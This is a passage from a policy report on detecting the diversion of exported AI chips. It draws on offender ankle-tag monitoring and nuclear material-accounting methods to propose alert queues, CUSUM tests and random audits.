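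If a chipmaker doesn't report an alert, its employees can. FinCEN evaluated 198 new whistleblower tips and referrals in fiscal 2025 and has proposed a rule to fully implement its financial rewards. A similar reward at BIS would give analysts a reason to report alerts that their managers had suppressed.

### Feedback and honest mistakes

Banks often don't learn whether their reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured, for example, how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results with the businesses that file them. Industry representatives told GAO that preparing the reports could take a lot of work and that they wanted more feedback. GAO made four recommendations, including regular feedback.

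BIS could do better because so few companies would report to it. Within 90 days of each report, it could tell the chipmaker whether the chips were diverted, whether they were being used lawfully, or whether the case was still unresolved. The chipmaker could then correct the weights in its scorecard. If a report is part of a secret investigation, BIS could delay the answer and include the result in a yearly total instead.

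Feedback shouldn't treat every report that leads nowhere as a mistake. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards, and those cases drew on 16,172 reports, an average of 437 each. Any one of those reports may have looked worthless until an investigator saw the others. A report about eight missing chips could become important if a second company loses a server through the same freight forwarder.

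The chip rule also needs to protect people who report in good faith. A cloud company whose next shipment stops could sue the chipmaker for breach of contract or defamation. Huizenga's amendment doesn't give chipmakers the protection from lawsuits that banks have, nor does it forbid them to tell a customer about a report. The rule should let a chipmaker ask a customer where a silent chip is, but forbid it to reveal that it has reported the chip to BIS. US protection might not bind a court in Malaysia, so the sales contract should also allow these reports.

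Chipmakers also need protection for honest decisions not to report, or they will forward every doubtful case. US bank examiners mainly assess whether a bank has a sound process for deciding. They generally don't criticize a single decision not to file unless the failure is significant or the bank acted in bad faith. BIS could promise not to fine a chipmaker for closing a case if an analyst followed the written procedure, obtained confirmation from someone other than the holder, and recorded the reason. The promise shouldn't cover a chipmaker that ignored evidence or let the account's salesperson decide.

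FinCEN now excuses banks from recording why they didn't file a report, but BIS shouldn't copy that. A chipmaker has more to gain than a bank does from not reporting, and without a record BIS couldn't tell an honest mistake from a favor to a customer. A paragraph per case would be enough. The chipmaker would have about 45,000 explained alerts a year, but many would come from shared outages, so one entry could cover hundreds of chips.

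## Handling lost signals and overload: lessons from GPS monitoring of offenders

A chipmaker's staff have to read 50,000 alerts a year before the company can explain or report them. Courts, prisons and probation services have had this problem for decades with the electronic ankle tags they put on people on bail, probation or parole. Their officers have overlooked real warnings among thousands of routine ones, and have jailed people whose equipment had probably just lost its signal.

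### What an ankle tag reports

A GPS tag is a small box on a strap that works out its position from satellite signals and sends it to a monitoring center over the mobile phone network. In Wisconsin's lifetime monitoring program, the wearer has to charge the tag for two and a half hours at a time (Weisburd 2023). Simpler radio tags only show whether the wearer is at home.

| Alert | What has happened | Possible innocent cause | Closest chip alert |
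|---|---|---|---|
| Zone breach | The tag is in a forbidden place, or away from home during a curfew | A late bus | Mismatch |
| Strap tamper | A sensor detects a cut, stretched or open strap | A knock | Invalid signature |
| Low battery | The tag will soon switch off | A power cut | None |
| Lost GPS | The tag can't work out where it is | Tall buildings | Unconfirmed location |
| Lost phone signal | The center can't hear from the tag | Poor rural coverage | Silent chip |

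GAO's *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), an audit of tagging in the US federal courts, describes most of these innocent causes. A tag that loses only its phone signal can usually store its positions and send them later, so an officer can see where the wearer went, but a silent chip keeps no record of where it has been.

### How many alerts each wearer raises

The other main recent source is the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), which covers England and Wales. An older comparison is *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked* (2013), for which Caruso and Riccardi asked 21 American agencies for a month of alarm data. They also report on a state audit in Tennessee.

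| Program and period | Wearers | Alerts | What became of them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2026 | 28,700 | 530,000 to 3 million a year | Staff sent 10–50% on to officials | National Audit Office |
| US federal courts, before trial, 2018–2022 | 43,989 | 1.1 million | Causes not recorded in a form anyone can count | GAO |
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | 26,343 | 256,408 | Not counted | Caruso and Riccardi |
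| Tennessee sample, 10 months | 68 | 11,347 | Officers left 80% neither cleared nor confirmed | Caruso and Riccardi |

Alerts in England and Wales work out at 18 to 105 per wearer a year, a range too wide to come from a proper count. Software errors cause 3 to 10 percent of alerts. Officials record an outcome for only 20 to 27 percent of the breach reports they receive, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action". On these figures, 1 to 7 percent of alerts led to recorded action. The share that led to any action could be much higher, because most outcomes are missing.

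In the US federal courts, 98 percent of tag wearers never absconded. About 880 did, or one absconder for every 1,250 alerts, although some of the other alerts were about lesser breaches such as a missed curfew. Chapman and Frazier's *False alarms* cites a University of Chicago analysis that found more than 80 percent of alerts in Cook County, Illinois, were bogus. According to Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022), the county had 3,845 people on tags in August 2022, the largest caseload of any US county or city.

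The earlier forecast for a million chips was 53,750 alerts a year, or about one for every 19 chips. At the lowest rate for England and Wales, a million chips would raise more than 18 million alerts a year. Chips should raise far fewer, since they sit in racks and answer once a day, while people move around and their tags report constantly. But the comparison is a reason to distrust a low forecast until somebody has run the system. Even 53,750 alerts a year is 147 a day. In April 2013, Delaware's 31 field officers each handled about 17 a day. At that pace, a chip desk (the staff who handle a monitor's alerts) would need nine people on duty every day of the year, unless it grouped alerts into cases.

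Knowing what causes alerts would help reduce them. GAO surveyed the chiefs of federal pretrial offices, and of the 79 who replied, 68 called poor phone coverage a moderate or extreme challenge. Sixty-three said the same of defective equipment, 54 of poor GPS signals and 36 of bad weather and disasters. Nobody could say how many alerts each cause produced, because officers described the alerts in free text. GAO recommended a sortable field but still listed that recommendation as open as of December 2025. The courts had only begun to test a fixed list of causes, starting with tamper alerts. A chip desk should have a fixed list of causes from its first day.

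### Forty-six tamper alerts in Syracuse

In early 2013 David Renz was awaiting trial in Syracuse, New York, on federal child pornography charges. On 14 March he took off his ankle tag and put it back together within a minute, according to Fox News' *Feds NY slaying child rape suspect removed ankle monitor so quickly*. He then killed a woman and raped her ten-year-old daughter. The monitoring company told court officers about the alert almost five hours later.

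Renz had practiced taking the tag apart and reassembling it, which set off 46 alerts in six weeks, according to *Seven years after David Renz attack*, from Rep. Katko's office. Caruso and Riccardi also report 46 alerts, but over nine weeks, and they include the alert on the day of the attack.

Officers never heard about most of these alerts because the company did not pass on any that lasted less than five minutes. Caruso and Riccardi report that the officers had asked for this rule after too many alarms from causes such as lost satellite signals. Fox News adds that tags also raised alerts when they bumped against something. According to the Associated Press (2014), a lawsuit instead blamed the vendor, claiming that the vendor had suggested the rule two years earlier. The suit also claimed that the rule kept 36 of the 46 alerts from officers, who mishandled the other 10.

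The five-minute rule can't be the whole explanation, since some alerts did reach the officers. An official review found that they had neither inspected Renz's tag nor recorded the alerts in his file. They usually did nothing, and at other times only told him to "stop messing with the transmitter."

This looks like alert fatigue, the tendency of people who see many false alarms to stop taking alarms seriously. If the lawsuit's count is right, about one alert a week got past the filter, which is not many to investigate when a man is awaiting trial on such charges. But poor supervision may explain just as much. The judge who ran the federal courts' administration said the office had not supervised Renz in the typical way and had since dismissed and demoted staff.

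A knock could easily have caused a single brief alert, but five alerts a week for nine weeks meant that either the tag was faulty or Renz was opening it. In both cases, an officer needed to inspect the strap.

### Jailed over a lost signal in Wisconsin

Aaron Hicks was on parole in Madison, Wisconsin, after serving a prison sentence for violent sex crimes, and had to wear a GPS tag for life. Wisconsin Watch (2013) describes three times when he went to jail because of an alert. In one case, his tag lost its signal while he was looking for an apartment. He did not notice a warning and spent three days in jail. In October 2011, the tag lost its signal again after he left a barbershop, and he spent another three days in jail. His parole agent later explained that tall buildings and nearby lakes can make it harder to get a signal.

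In June 2012 the system recorded that Hicks had spent two hours out of range of his tracker, a separate unit he carried. He wrote that he had left it on the kitchen table while he watched basketball in the next room, as he had done before without an alert. He refused to admit a violation and spent 51 days in jail.

Much of this rests on Hicks's own statements, but 12 other wearers told Wisconsin Watch that the system repeatedly raised false alerts and that they were jailed because of them. The state's Department of Corrections said it knew of no problems with the technology. According to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism (2013), the department had used the system since 2007 but had never audited it and did not track how often alerts led to jail, so it had little way of knowing whether there were problems.

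A later review of state records by the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism found that the state's monitoring center lost its phone connection with 895 wearers a total of 56,853 times, or about 64 times each. Lost satellite signals caused another 32,766 alerts, half of them serious enough to investigate. The center issued 52 arrest warrants, 13 of them for people whose equipment was having technical problems around the same time.

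That overlap is large enough that somebody should have tested each device before asking for a warrant. It doesn't prove that faulty equipment caused a quarter of the warrants, since a wearer with a bad battery can also break a curfew.

Massachusetts dealt with a similar alert with much less trouble. WGBH's *Electronic shackles* (2020) describes a 75-year-old parolee in a wheelchair whose tag lost its signal inside a second-hand store. A state worker phoned him, and he went out to the parking lot to reconnect. He found it embarrassing, but he didn't go to jail.

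A chip desk's equivalent of the phone call is a request to reconnect the server and have the chip sign a reply. The desk should also confirm that its own landmark and the site's network were working before anyone holds a customer's next shipment over silent chips.

### Waiting periods and automatic clearing

A waiting period holds back an alert until the problem has lasted for a set time. MPR News' *Crimes on electronic monitoring rare in Minn* (2013) explains that state agents in Minnesota chose this time according to risk. When a predatory sex offender went out of range, some agents wanted to be told immediately and the rest within 30 minutes. For people who posed less risk, some accepted a wait of up to two hours.

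This makes sense for a lost signal, because most innocent losses are short, but it fails for tampering, which can take only seconds. If the lawsuit's count is right, the Syracuse rule removed 78 percent of the tamper alerts about Renz from the officers' workload, and all of them were real.

A chip desk should therefore apply a waiting period, such as the three missed daily checks used earlier, only to silence and slow replies. It should review an invalid signature, or a fast reply from the wrong place, the same day. It should also count silences shorter than the waiting period, and open a case when a chip misses, say, six checks in 30 days. If lawful chips missed 1 percent of their daily checks at random, only about one in two million would miss six in a given 30 days. Real faults cluster, so there would be more cases than that, but most of those chips would need repair anyway.

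Automatic clearing closes an alert when the signal returns. It suits low batteries and lost GPS, which a wearer can often fix by plugging in the tag or standing near a window. The prison and probation service for England and Wales is developing a system that would warn wearers directly so they could correct a breach themselves. The National Audit Office reports that work on the prototype was on hold until June 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how many alerts it would prevent.

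The danger is that a device can look normal again after a real breach, as Renz's reassembled tag did. A chip desk can let software clear a silence if the chip returns with a valid signature from the permitted area before the third missed check, as long as the gap stays on file. Once a case is open, the reply should only start the 30 days of normal replies needed to close it. Software should never clear an invalid signature or a reply from the wrong place just because the next check is normal. (Smugglers could exploit even careful clearing rules, which is a separate problem.)

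### Separate queues and monitoring centers

In the US federal courts, "key" alerts, such as tampering, go straight to an officer, who has to investigate immediately. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, two to three alerts per person a month need immediate investigation. Most districts send certain other alerts to a contractor's call center, where staff follow a written script and pass on only the alerts they can't resolve. Officers also get extra time to investigate six kinds of schedule alerts for low-risk wearers.

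Of the 75 chiefs who told GAO that their districts use the call center, 74 said it reduces officers' work outside normal hours. This matters because 44 percent of alerts arrive between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. But these are the chiefs' opinions about workload, and they don't show whether the call center has missed anything serious.

California has the clearest figures on workload. Its tags sent 1.5 million alerts in 2009–10, and a typical parole agent spent 44 percent of the week reviewing tracking data and 12 percent in the field, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Parole alerts drop as state refines GPS ankle bracelet tracking*. In 2011 the state began requiring its suppliers to sort routine alerts from urgent ones. The tags sent fewer than 744,000 alerts in 2011–12, about half as many if both figures cover two years. Sorting didn't stop people from removing their tags, though, and in 2013 state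 officials admitted that thousands of sex offenders had done so and become fugitives.

Agencies can also sort alerts badly. Mississippi PEER, the legislature's review committee, found that the state's corrections department had 57 categories of key alert, and advised it to review them to reduce the number of notifications. Orange County, Florida, turned off too many, keeping immediate notifications only for attempts to remove a tag. Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial for a home invasion, then broke his curfew 53 times in one month without a response. Prosecutors said that during one of those violations he shot three people and killed a man who was due to testify against him.

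A chip desk could use three queues. Invalid signatures and fast replies from the wrong place go in the urgent queue. Groups of silent servers at a working site go in the second, for review within a day or two. Single silent chips go in the third, which can wait for a weekly review. Each queue needs a maximum age for its cases, so that those in the slowest queue aren't ignored as Orange County's curfew alerts were.

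Screening also needs enough staff. Tennessee closed its 24-hour screening center in 2011 to save money, after lawmakers had more than doubled the number of sex offenders who had to wear tags. The audit that found 80 percent of alerts unresolved came the next year. The closure was probably only part of the cause, because officers in the tracking unit had 40 cases each, against a recommended 25. In Florida, a small private company had one person on call for 81 wearers. After a shooting, the company took six hours to tell anyone that the suspect had removed his tag.

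People screening chip alerts could follow a short script, as the federal call center does. Before contacting a chip's holder, they would check for a fault affecting several chips and for any notice that the chip was being moved or repaired.

### Deadlines and replacement devices

In 2013 a Colorado parole officer took five days to check on a man whose tag had raised a tamper alert. By the time officers issued a warrant, authorities say, he had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system. Colorado then gave officers two hours to respond to tamper alerts. A deadline doesn't guarantee that officers will meet it. Texas required parole officers to resolve alerts within one business day, but *An Audit Report on Selected Parole Functions* found that its parole division did not always meet its supervision rules in fiscal 2007.

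In England and Wales, the deadline for handling a breach covers only one step. Serco, which runs the monitoring center, has 29 to 53 hours after a breach to send officials the details. By February 2026 it took 20 hours on average and met the deadline in over 95 percent of cases. But the National Audit Office found no data on how quickly police and probation officers then respond, and both services told the auditors that they lack the staff to respond promptly.

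Serco's target for fitting tags had a similar flaw. In February 2026 it made two attempts on time in 95 percent of cases, as its contract required, but fitted a tag to only 62 percent of the people it visited. A chip desk with a target for letters sent could also meet it while the chips stayed missing. The deadlines in the timetable for silent chips should run until somebody records a supported explanation or escalates the case, and the desk should publish the share of cases it resolves.

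Replacing the device is sometimes the right response to repeated alerts. Prison Legal News' *GPS monitoring system in Los Angeles plagued by false alerts, ignored alarms* reports that in November 2013 Los Angeles County told its supplier that one in four GPS tags was faulty. In Wisconsin, 93 of 135 requests for technical help concerned batteries or charging.

The federal contractor, however, told GAO that only 3.6 percent of the GPS tags and 8.2 percent of the radio tags that officers returned had failed. The contractor and court officials usually blamed the surroundings or bad installation. The contractor has an interest in saying so, but court reviews partly support the claim. In 60 of 114 reviews of district offices, officers had not properly tested a tag's range when they installed it.

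Replacing a silent chip won't fix a bad cable, just as replacing a GPS tag won't help a wearer who lives in a dead spot. It also puts a new identity in the rack, which can cause more alerts. The desk should first ask the holder to swap network ports between the silent server and a working neighbor. If the neighbor then goes silent and the first server recovers, the port or cable is at fault. If the same server stays silent, a technician can test the hardware and replace it if necessary.

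### What doesn't carry over to chips

Officers who monitor ankle tags have to respond quickly because a person who removes a tag can hurt somebody within the hour. A smuggled chip has to be transported and installed before anyone can use it, so taking a day or two to follow up on a silent chip does little harm. The desk therefore doesn't need officers on call overnight to answer every alert.

A chip also has no liberty to lose, whereas Hicks lost 57 days over three alerts. The desk can therefore ask a holder to unplug a chip, open its server or send it to an embassy on much weaker grounds than an arrest would require. A hold on the holder's next shipment could harm its business, so it needs better evidence than a request to test a chip.

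Unlike a tag, a chip can also lawfully be off for months. England and Wales now count people as unmonitored once their tag has been disconnected for 14 days, which is reasonable because wearers have to keep their tags charged. The same limit would flag chips in storage or on closed networks, which the register should already list as offline.

That status can hide problems if nobody updates it. In March 2026 the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 people with an active order but no recorded tag, 24 percent of those who should have had one. It did not know how many were unmonitored, because some cases had stayed open by mistake. Its count of tagged people also included some whose tags had been disconnected for two weeks or more. Every offline entry in a chip register should therefore have an end date, and the desk should never count offline chips among those it has located.

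Chips have an advantage over offenders' GPS tags because each sits among thousands of others like it. When Hicks lost his signal outside a barbershop, his agent had no other tag nearby to compare with his. A chip-monitoring desk can compare a silent chip with its neighbors within seconds, unless the whole site has gone silent.

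## Detecting diversion kept within the normal rate of losses and errors

Comparing a silent chip with its neighbors helps only if the monitor investigates the silence. Some chips in every large fleet fail and are permanently removed, and a monitor with few staff will accept some losses without question. A dishonest holder, or a dishonest employee of an honest holder, can hide diverted chips among those losses.

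### Twenty extra chips a year

Suppose a customer has 10,000 chips and replaces 0.45 percent of them a year, the rate on the Delta system. The monitor would then expect 45 removals a year. If chips fail independently, the yearly number has a standard deviation of about √45, or 6.7. A cautious monitor might open a case only when removals exceed 65, about three standard deviations above the average. A lawful customer would exceed that limit about once in 500 years, so 50 such customers would cause about one false case a decade.

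That low false-alert rate leaves room for about 20 extra removals per customer per year. If all 50 customers used it, 1,000 chips a year could disappear without any one customer's count looking unusual. A customer that diverted 20 chips every year would exceed the limit almost half the time, because its real failures vary. But the monitor shouldn't rely on this, because customers know how many chips have really failed and can divert fewer when failures are high.

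Adding up removals over several years works better. The expected total over three years is 135, with a standard deviation of 11.6, and this customer has 195. The excess of 60 is about 5.2 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

A running total can reveal diversion because the excess grows in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with its square root. If a customer diverts d chips a year, the excess after n years is d√n/6.7 standard deviations. Ten chips a year would reach three standard deviations after about four years, but five a year would take about 16. Combining all 50 customers' removals is faster. They should total 2,250 a year, with a standard deviation of 47, so an extra 1,000 would be obvious in the first year, although the total wouldn't show who was responsible.

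Tolerating silent chips creates the same kind of allowance. If 2 percent of lawful chips go silent for 30 days in a year, the monitor expects 200 such chips in this fleet, and about 42 more could go silent without exceeding a limit of three standard deviations. This matters less if the monitor keeps a file open on every silent chip until somebody explains the silence. A chip that the holder has reported as broken is a greater risk, because the monitor may stop looking for it.

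### When nobody knows the true failure rate

The 5.2 figure is correct only if chips fail independently and the monitor knows the true rate, and neither is quite true. Delta's rate is so uncertain that a fleet of 10,000 chips could have anywhere from 16 to 97 removals a year.

If λ is the expected number of removals a year and the rate is uncertain by a fraction u, the variance of an n-year total is

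λn + (uλn)²

The table uses an uncertainty of 20 percent. It also shows what happens if the maker replaces a whole board of eight GPUs whenever one fails, keeping the average at 45 removals.

| Assumption | Extra removals allowed in one year | Standard deviation over three years | Excess of 60, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, known rate | 20 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Removals in groups of eight | 57 | 32.9 | 1.8 |
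| Rate uncertain by 20% | 34 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| Both | 63 | 42.5 | 1.4 |

In the last three rows, the running total no longer reveals the diversion. Counting boards instead of chips would mostly fix the grouping problem. Waiting longer doesn't fix an uncertain rate, because an error of nine chips a year in that rate accumulates as steadily as the 20 chips diverted each year. The excess therefore never exceeds 2.2 standard deviations.

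### Material accounting in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has worked on this problem for decades. A plant that processes tonnes of plutonium can't measure it to the last gram. Inspectors therefore draw up a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

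If nobody has taken anything, the result should be zero apart from measurement error. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, describe the standard test, which raises an alarm when the balance is above a threshold. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of σ and someone has taken an amount M, then

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value, and z depends on the false-alarm probability the inspector accepts. For a probability of 5 percent, z is 1.645.

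*A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) sets targets of at most a 5 percent false-alarm probability and a 10 percent chance of missing a diversion. Meeting both targets requires M to be at least 2.9σ. In the chip fleet, that is about 20 chips a year, so a tighter limit could catch most of what the three-deviation limit lets through. But 50 lawful customers would then cause two or three false cases a year instead of one a decade.

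Persistent errors are a serious problem for nuclear inspectors too. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, modeled a plant that processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Over 300 working days, the plutonium balance had a standard deviation of 154 kg, mostly because the same instrument errors recurred in every five-day period. Recalibrating after each period would have reduced it to about 21 kg, which is still more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

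Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted and identified individually, so nobody has to measure them. Almost all the uncertainty comes from accepting a holder's word that a chip has failed.

### Slow and sudden losses

Avenhaus and Zamir also consider an operator who can spread a diversion over several periods in the way that is hardest to detect. If the speed of detection doesn't matter, the inspector should ignore the separate results and test their sum. Similarly, for samples of nuclear items, *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains that a statistic for the whole group is better at detecting many small falsifications than checking each item against its own threshold.

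Testing only the sum delays the alarm until the end, which could be three years after the first chip left. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes a decision after every period. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory quality control. Each month the monitor updates a score:

new score = max(0, old score + removals − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running score for each customer. Each month it adds the number of removals minus a value k, and sets the score to zero if the result is negative. Because k is slightly above the normal number of removals, the score usually stays near zero. The test opens a case when the score exceeds a limit h. Since the score can't go below zero, a customer can't use months with few removals to offset later months with many.

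The fleet of 10,000 chips should average 3.75 removals a month. Suppose k is 4.5 and the limit, h, is 15. A customer that diverts 20 chips a year averages 5.4 removals a month, so its score rises by about 0.9 a month and passes the limit after roughly a year and a half. If 40 chips disappear at once, the score passes the limit that month. A lawful customer would trigger a false case roughly once a century, by a standard approximation.

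Avenhaus and colleagues compared such tests on their model plant. They simulated a loss of 30 kg within 60 five-day periods and set the total false-alarm probability at 5 percent. The table shows how often each test detected the loss.

| How the loss was spread | Each period tested separately | CUSUM | Plain running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the first 40 periods | 13% | 76% | 8% |
| Over two blocks of six periods | 59% | 91% | 6% |
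| Over eight periods, one in every five | 19% | 83% | 6% |

CUSUM did best in all three cases, by the widest margin when the loss was slow. The plain running total's detection rate was barely above its 5 percent false-alarm rate, because the persistent instrument errors masked the losses. The other two tests in the table used balances adjusted for those errors, as estimated from earlier periods.

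That adjustment can miss a loss that starts in the first period and never changes, because such a loss looks much like a persistent error. Similarly, a customer that had diverted a few chips every month since it opened would make its own inflated removal rate look normal. The monitor therefore has to get the expected rate from something other than that customer's history.

No test was best in every respect, and Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running them all at once because false alarms would get out of control. Five independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm probability, would together raise at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. A chip monitor should therefore choose one main test for slow losses and keep using it.

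### Inspection as a game

Unlike a broken GPU, a holder can change its behavior in response to the test. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys models that account for this by extending an ordinary statistical test into a game between an inspector and the party under inspection.

In the basic game of Avenhaus and Zamir, an operator gains 1 from an undetected diversion and loses b if caught. A false alarm costs an honest operator h. If D is the detection probability and α the false-alarm probability, diversion is worth (1 − D) − bD on average, and honesty is worth −hα. Honesty is at least as attractive when

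D ≥ (1 + hα) / (1 + b)

Suppose a false alarm costs a holder half of what it could gain by diverting chips, and 5 percent of honest holders suffer one. If getting caught costs twice the gain, the monitor needs a detection probability of about 34 percent to deter diversion. If getting caught costs nine times the gain, perhaps because the holder can't buy any more chips, about 10 percent is enough. A shell company that can close may lose only a tenth of the gain, and deterring it would take a detection probability of 93 percent.

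False alarms make deterrence harder because they also punish honest holders. If half of those holders had a false alarm, the 34 percent in the example would rise to 42 percent.

In the model, less than a critical amount of plutonium is worthless to the operator. Chips have no such threshold, since a smuggler can sell a single GPU. This makes even small diversions profitable, so the monitor can't assume that a holder will attempt only large ones.

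A promise to keep false alarms low can help the inspected party hide a diversion. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) studies inspectors who must keep false positives below 5 percent. The host country can choose the conditions that require the highest alarm threshold, which lowers the inspectors' chance of detecting a diversion.

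If a chip monitor based each customer's limit for losses and errors on that customer's own history, a company with frequent outages and messy repair records would get the loosest limit. Limits should depend on the type of fleet, and an unusually erratic record should make an audit more likely.

### Returns, running totals and comparisons

Requiring holders to return failed chips would remove most of the allowance. The maker would confirm each chip's identity, and the monitor would need to allow only for returns that got lost. If 2 percent of returns went missing, the monitor would expect about one of the 45 chips to be unaccounted for, and a three-standard-deviation limit would allow about three more instead of 20.

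The 50 customers would return 2,250 chips a year. Shipping and examining them would cost $450,000, assuming $200 per chip. Makers already receive many of these chips under warranty, so the extra cost should be lower. Some banks and military contractors destroy failed hardware for security reasons, and an inspector would have to watch them do it.

Running totals take little work once the monitor has a register, but it should keep them for each common owner as well as each customer. Ten companies with 1,000 chips each would have a combined allowance of about 64 chips a year if they were treated as separate customers, but only 20 if they were treated as one fleet of 10,000. Finding the common owner takes work, and some ownership is hidden.

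Avellar and Grunewald expect a central registry of chip ownership to reveal inconsistent reports and patterns of diversion. They add that including re-exports from third countries would require cooperation that some governments may not give. A running total based only on US exports would miss chips that a reseller moved between two of its customers.

Because the normal failure rate is uncertain, it helps to compare a customer's failure rate with those of fleets that have the same chip model and are similar in age, cooling and workload. Chipmakers already have much of the repair data, but cloud companies may not want competitors or governments to see how often their hardware fails.

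The comparison fleets also have to be free of diversion. If all 50 customers diverted 20 chips a year, 65 removals would look normal. The comparison should therefore include some fleets from which the maker has received and identified every failed chip, even if those fleets are in the United States.

### Random audits that ignore the score

A holder that knows it has a low risk score may expect nobody to visit. Random audits remove that assurance. If 1 percent of chips are missing and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the CNAS formula given earlier requires checking

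ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

chips, which rounds up to 299. Checking 69 gives a 50 percent chance, and raising the chance to 99 percent takes 459. At the $200 per chip that CNAS assumed, 299 checks cost about $60,000 for one customer, or $3 million for all 50.

The formula treats the fleet as very large. For a fleet of exactly 10,000 chips with 100 missing, 294 checks are enough, and the IAEA's approximate formula gives 296. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's sample was never more than three items larger than the exact method's in cases relevant to safeguards.

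According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), IAEA inspectors make rough measurements of many containers to find large losses from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small losses from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. Chip enforcement could similarly combine remote pings of many chips with physical audits of a random sample.

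But an audit of 299 chips is too small to reliably detect the slow diversion described earlier. Twenty missing chips are only 0.2 percent of the fleet, so the audit would have about a 45 percent chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 1,390 checks.

An auditor can also draw the sample from the wrong list. If the holder has reported the diverted chips as failures, sampling the chips it still claims to have won't reveal the diversion. The auditor should also sample the 65 reported removals and ask to see the dead chips, or the maker's record of receiving them. Since 20 of the 65 were diverted, a random sample of eight has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. That would cost about $1,600 at the same price, as long as the holder has to keep its dead chips until the auditor has chosen which ones to check.

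Audits also make up for weaknesses in continuous monitoring. Jarman and Smith (2016), in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, show that the detection probabilities of the two are fairly easy to combine. If a running total has a 50 percent chance of catching a diversion and an independent audit has a 45 percent chance, at least one will catch it about 73 percent of the time.

### What to keep secret

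In a later version of their game, Avenhaus and Zamir let the operator abandon a diversion if the first balance looks too suspicious. A chip holder that could see its running total and the exact limit could do the same. Keeping the limit secret and occasionally changing it slightly makes it harder for the holder to stay just below it.

Keeping the limit secret hurts honest holders, who can't tell whether a bad batch of GPUs will bring an inspector and can't challenge a limit they don't know. Employees may also leak the limit. Exceeding a secret limit should therefore lead only to questions or an audit, and any penalty should depend on what the audit finds and on public rules.

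Game theory also gives an argument for openness about how inspections are scheduled. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analyzes an inspector with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to a randomized schedule, announcing how the dates will be chosen but not the dates themselves, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

BIS could publish how often it audits on average and what happens to a holder that fails, while keeping the random draw secret. It should also avoid revealing when it has used up the year's visits. If holders learned in October that BIS had no visits left, the audits would not deter anyone until January.

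### Do smugglers need to be this careful?

The largest smuggling schemes don't seem to need to hide diversion within normal losses. The 1,000 chips a year in the example are less than 0.5% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe thousands of dummy servers, a very different method from passing off diverted chips as a few extra GPU failures. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that auditors at first couldn't find would have immediately exceeded any sensible limit on losses.

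For now, the objection is mostly right. A monitor with one analyst should look for missing halls full of servers before it studies monthly failure counts. The IAEA learned something similar from its failure in Iraq, and Avellar and Grunewald recount that it then began drawing on a broad range of information about each country. Even an exact chip ledger won't cover chips that were never enrolled.

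But the schemes prosecutors describe took place when almost nobody was checking chips remotely. If location checks make it risky to move whole shipments, some smugglers may turn to slower methods. Nobody knows how many would, and the known cases can't be used to estimate it. An established cloud company, or an employee stealing from it, also has more reason to hide losses among normal failures than a shell company that plans to disappear. At about $31,000 per chip, diverting 1,000 chips a year this way would move $31 million worth of hardware.

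The monitor can prepare for this kind of diversion without taking much time away from larger cases. It should start by requiring the return of failed chips and checking a small random sample of reported removals, because neither step depends on knowing the true failure rate. It can set CUSUM limits once the returned chips have provided a few years of reliable data.
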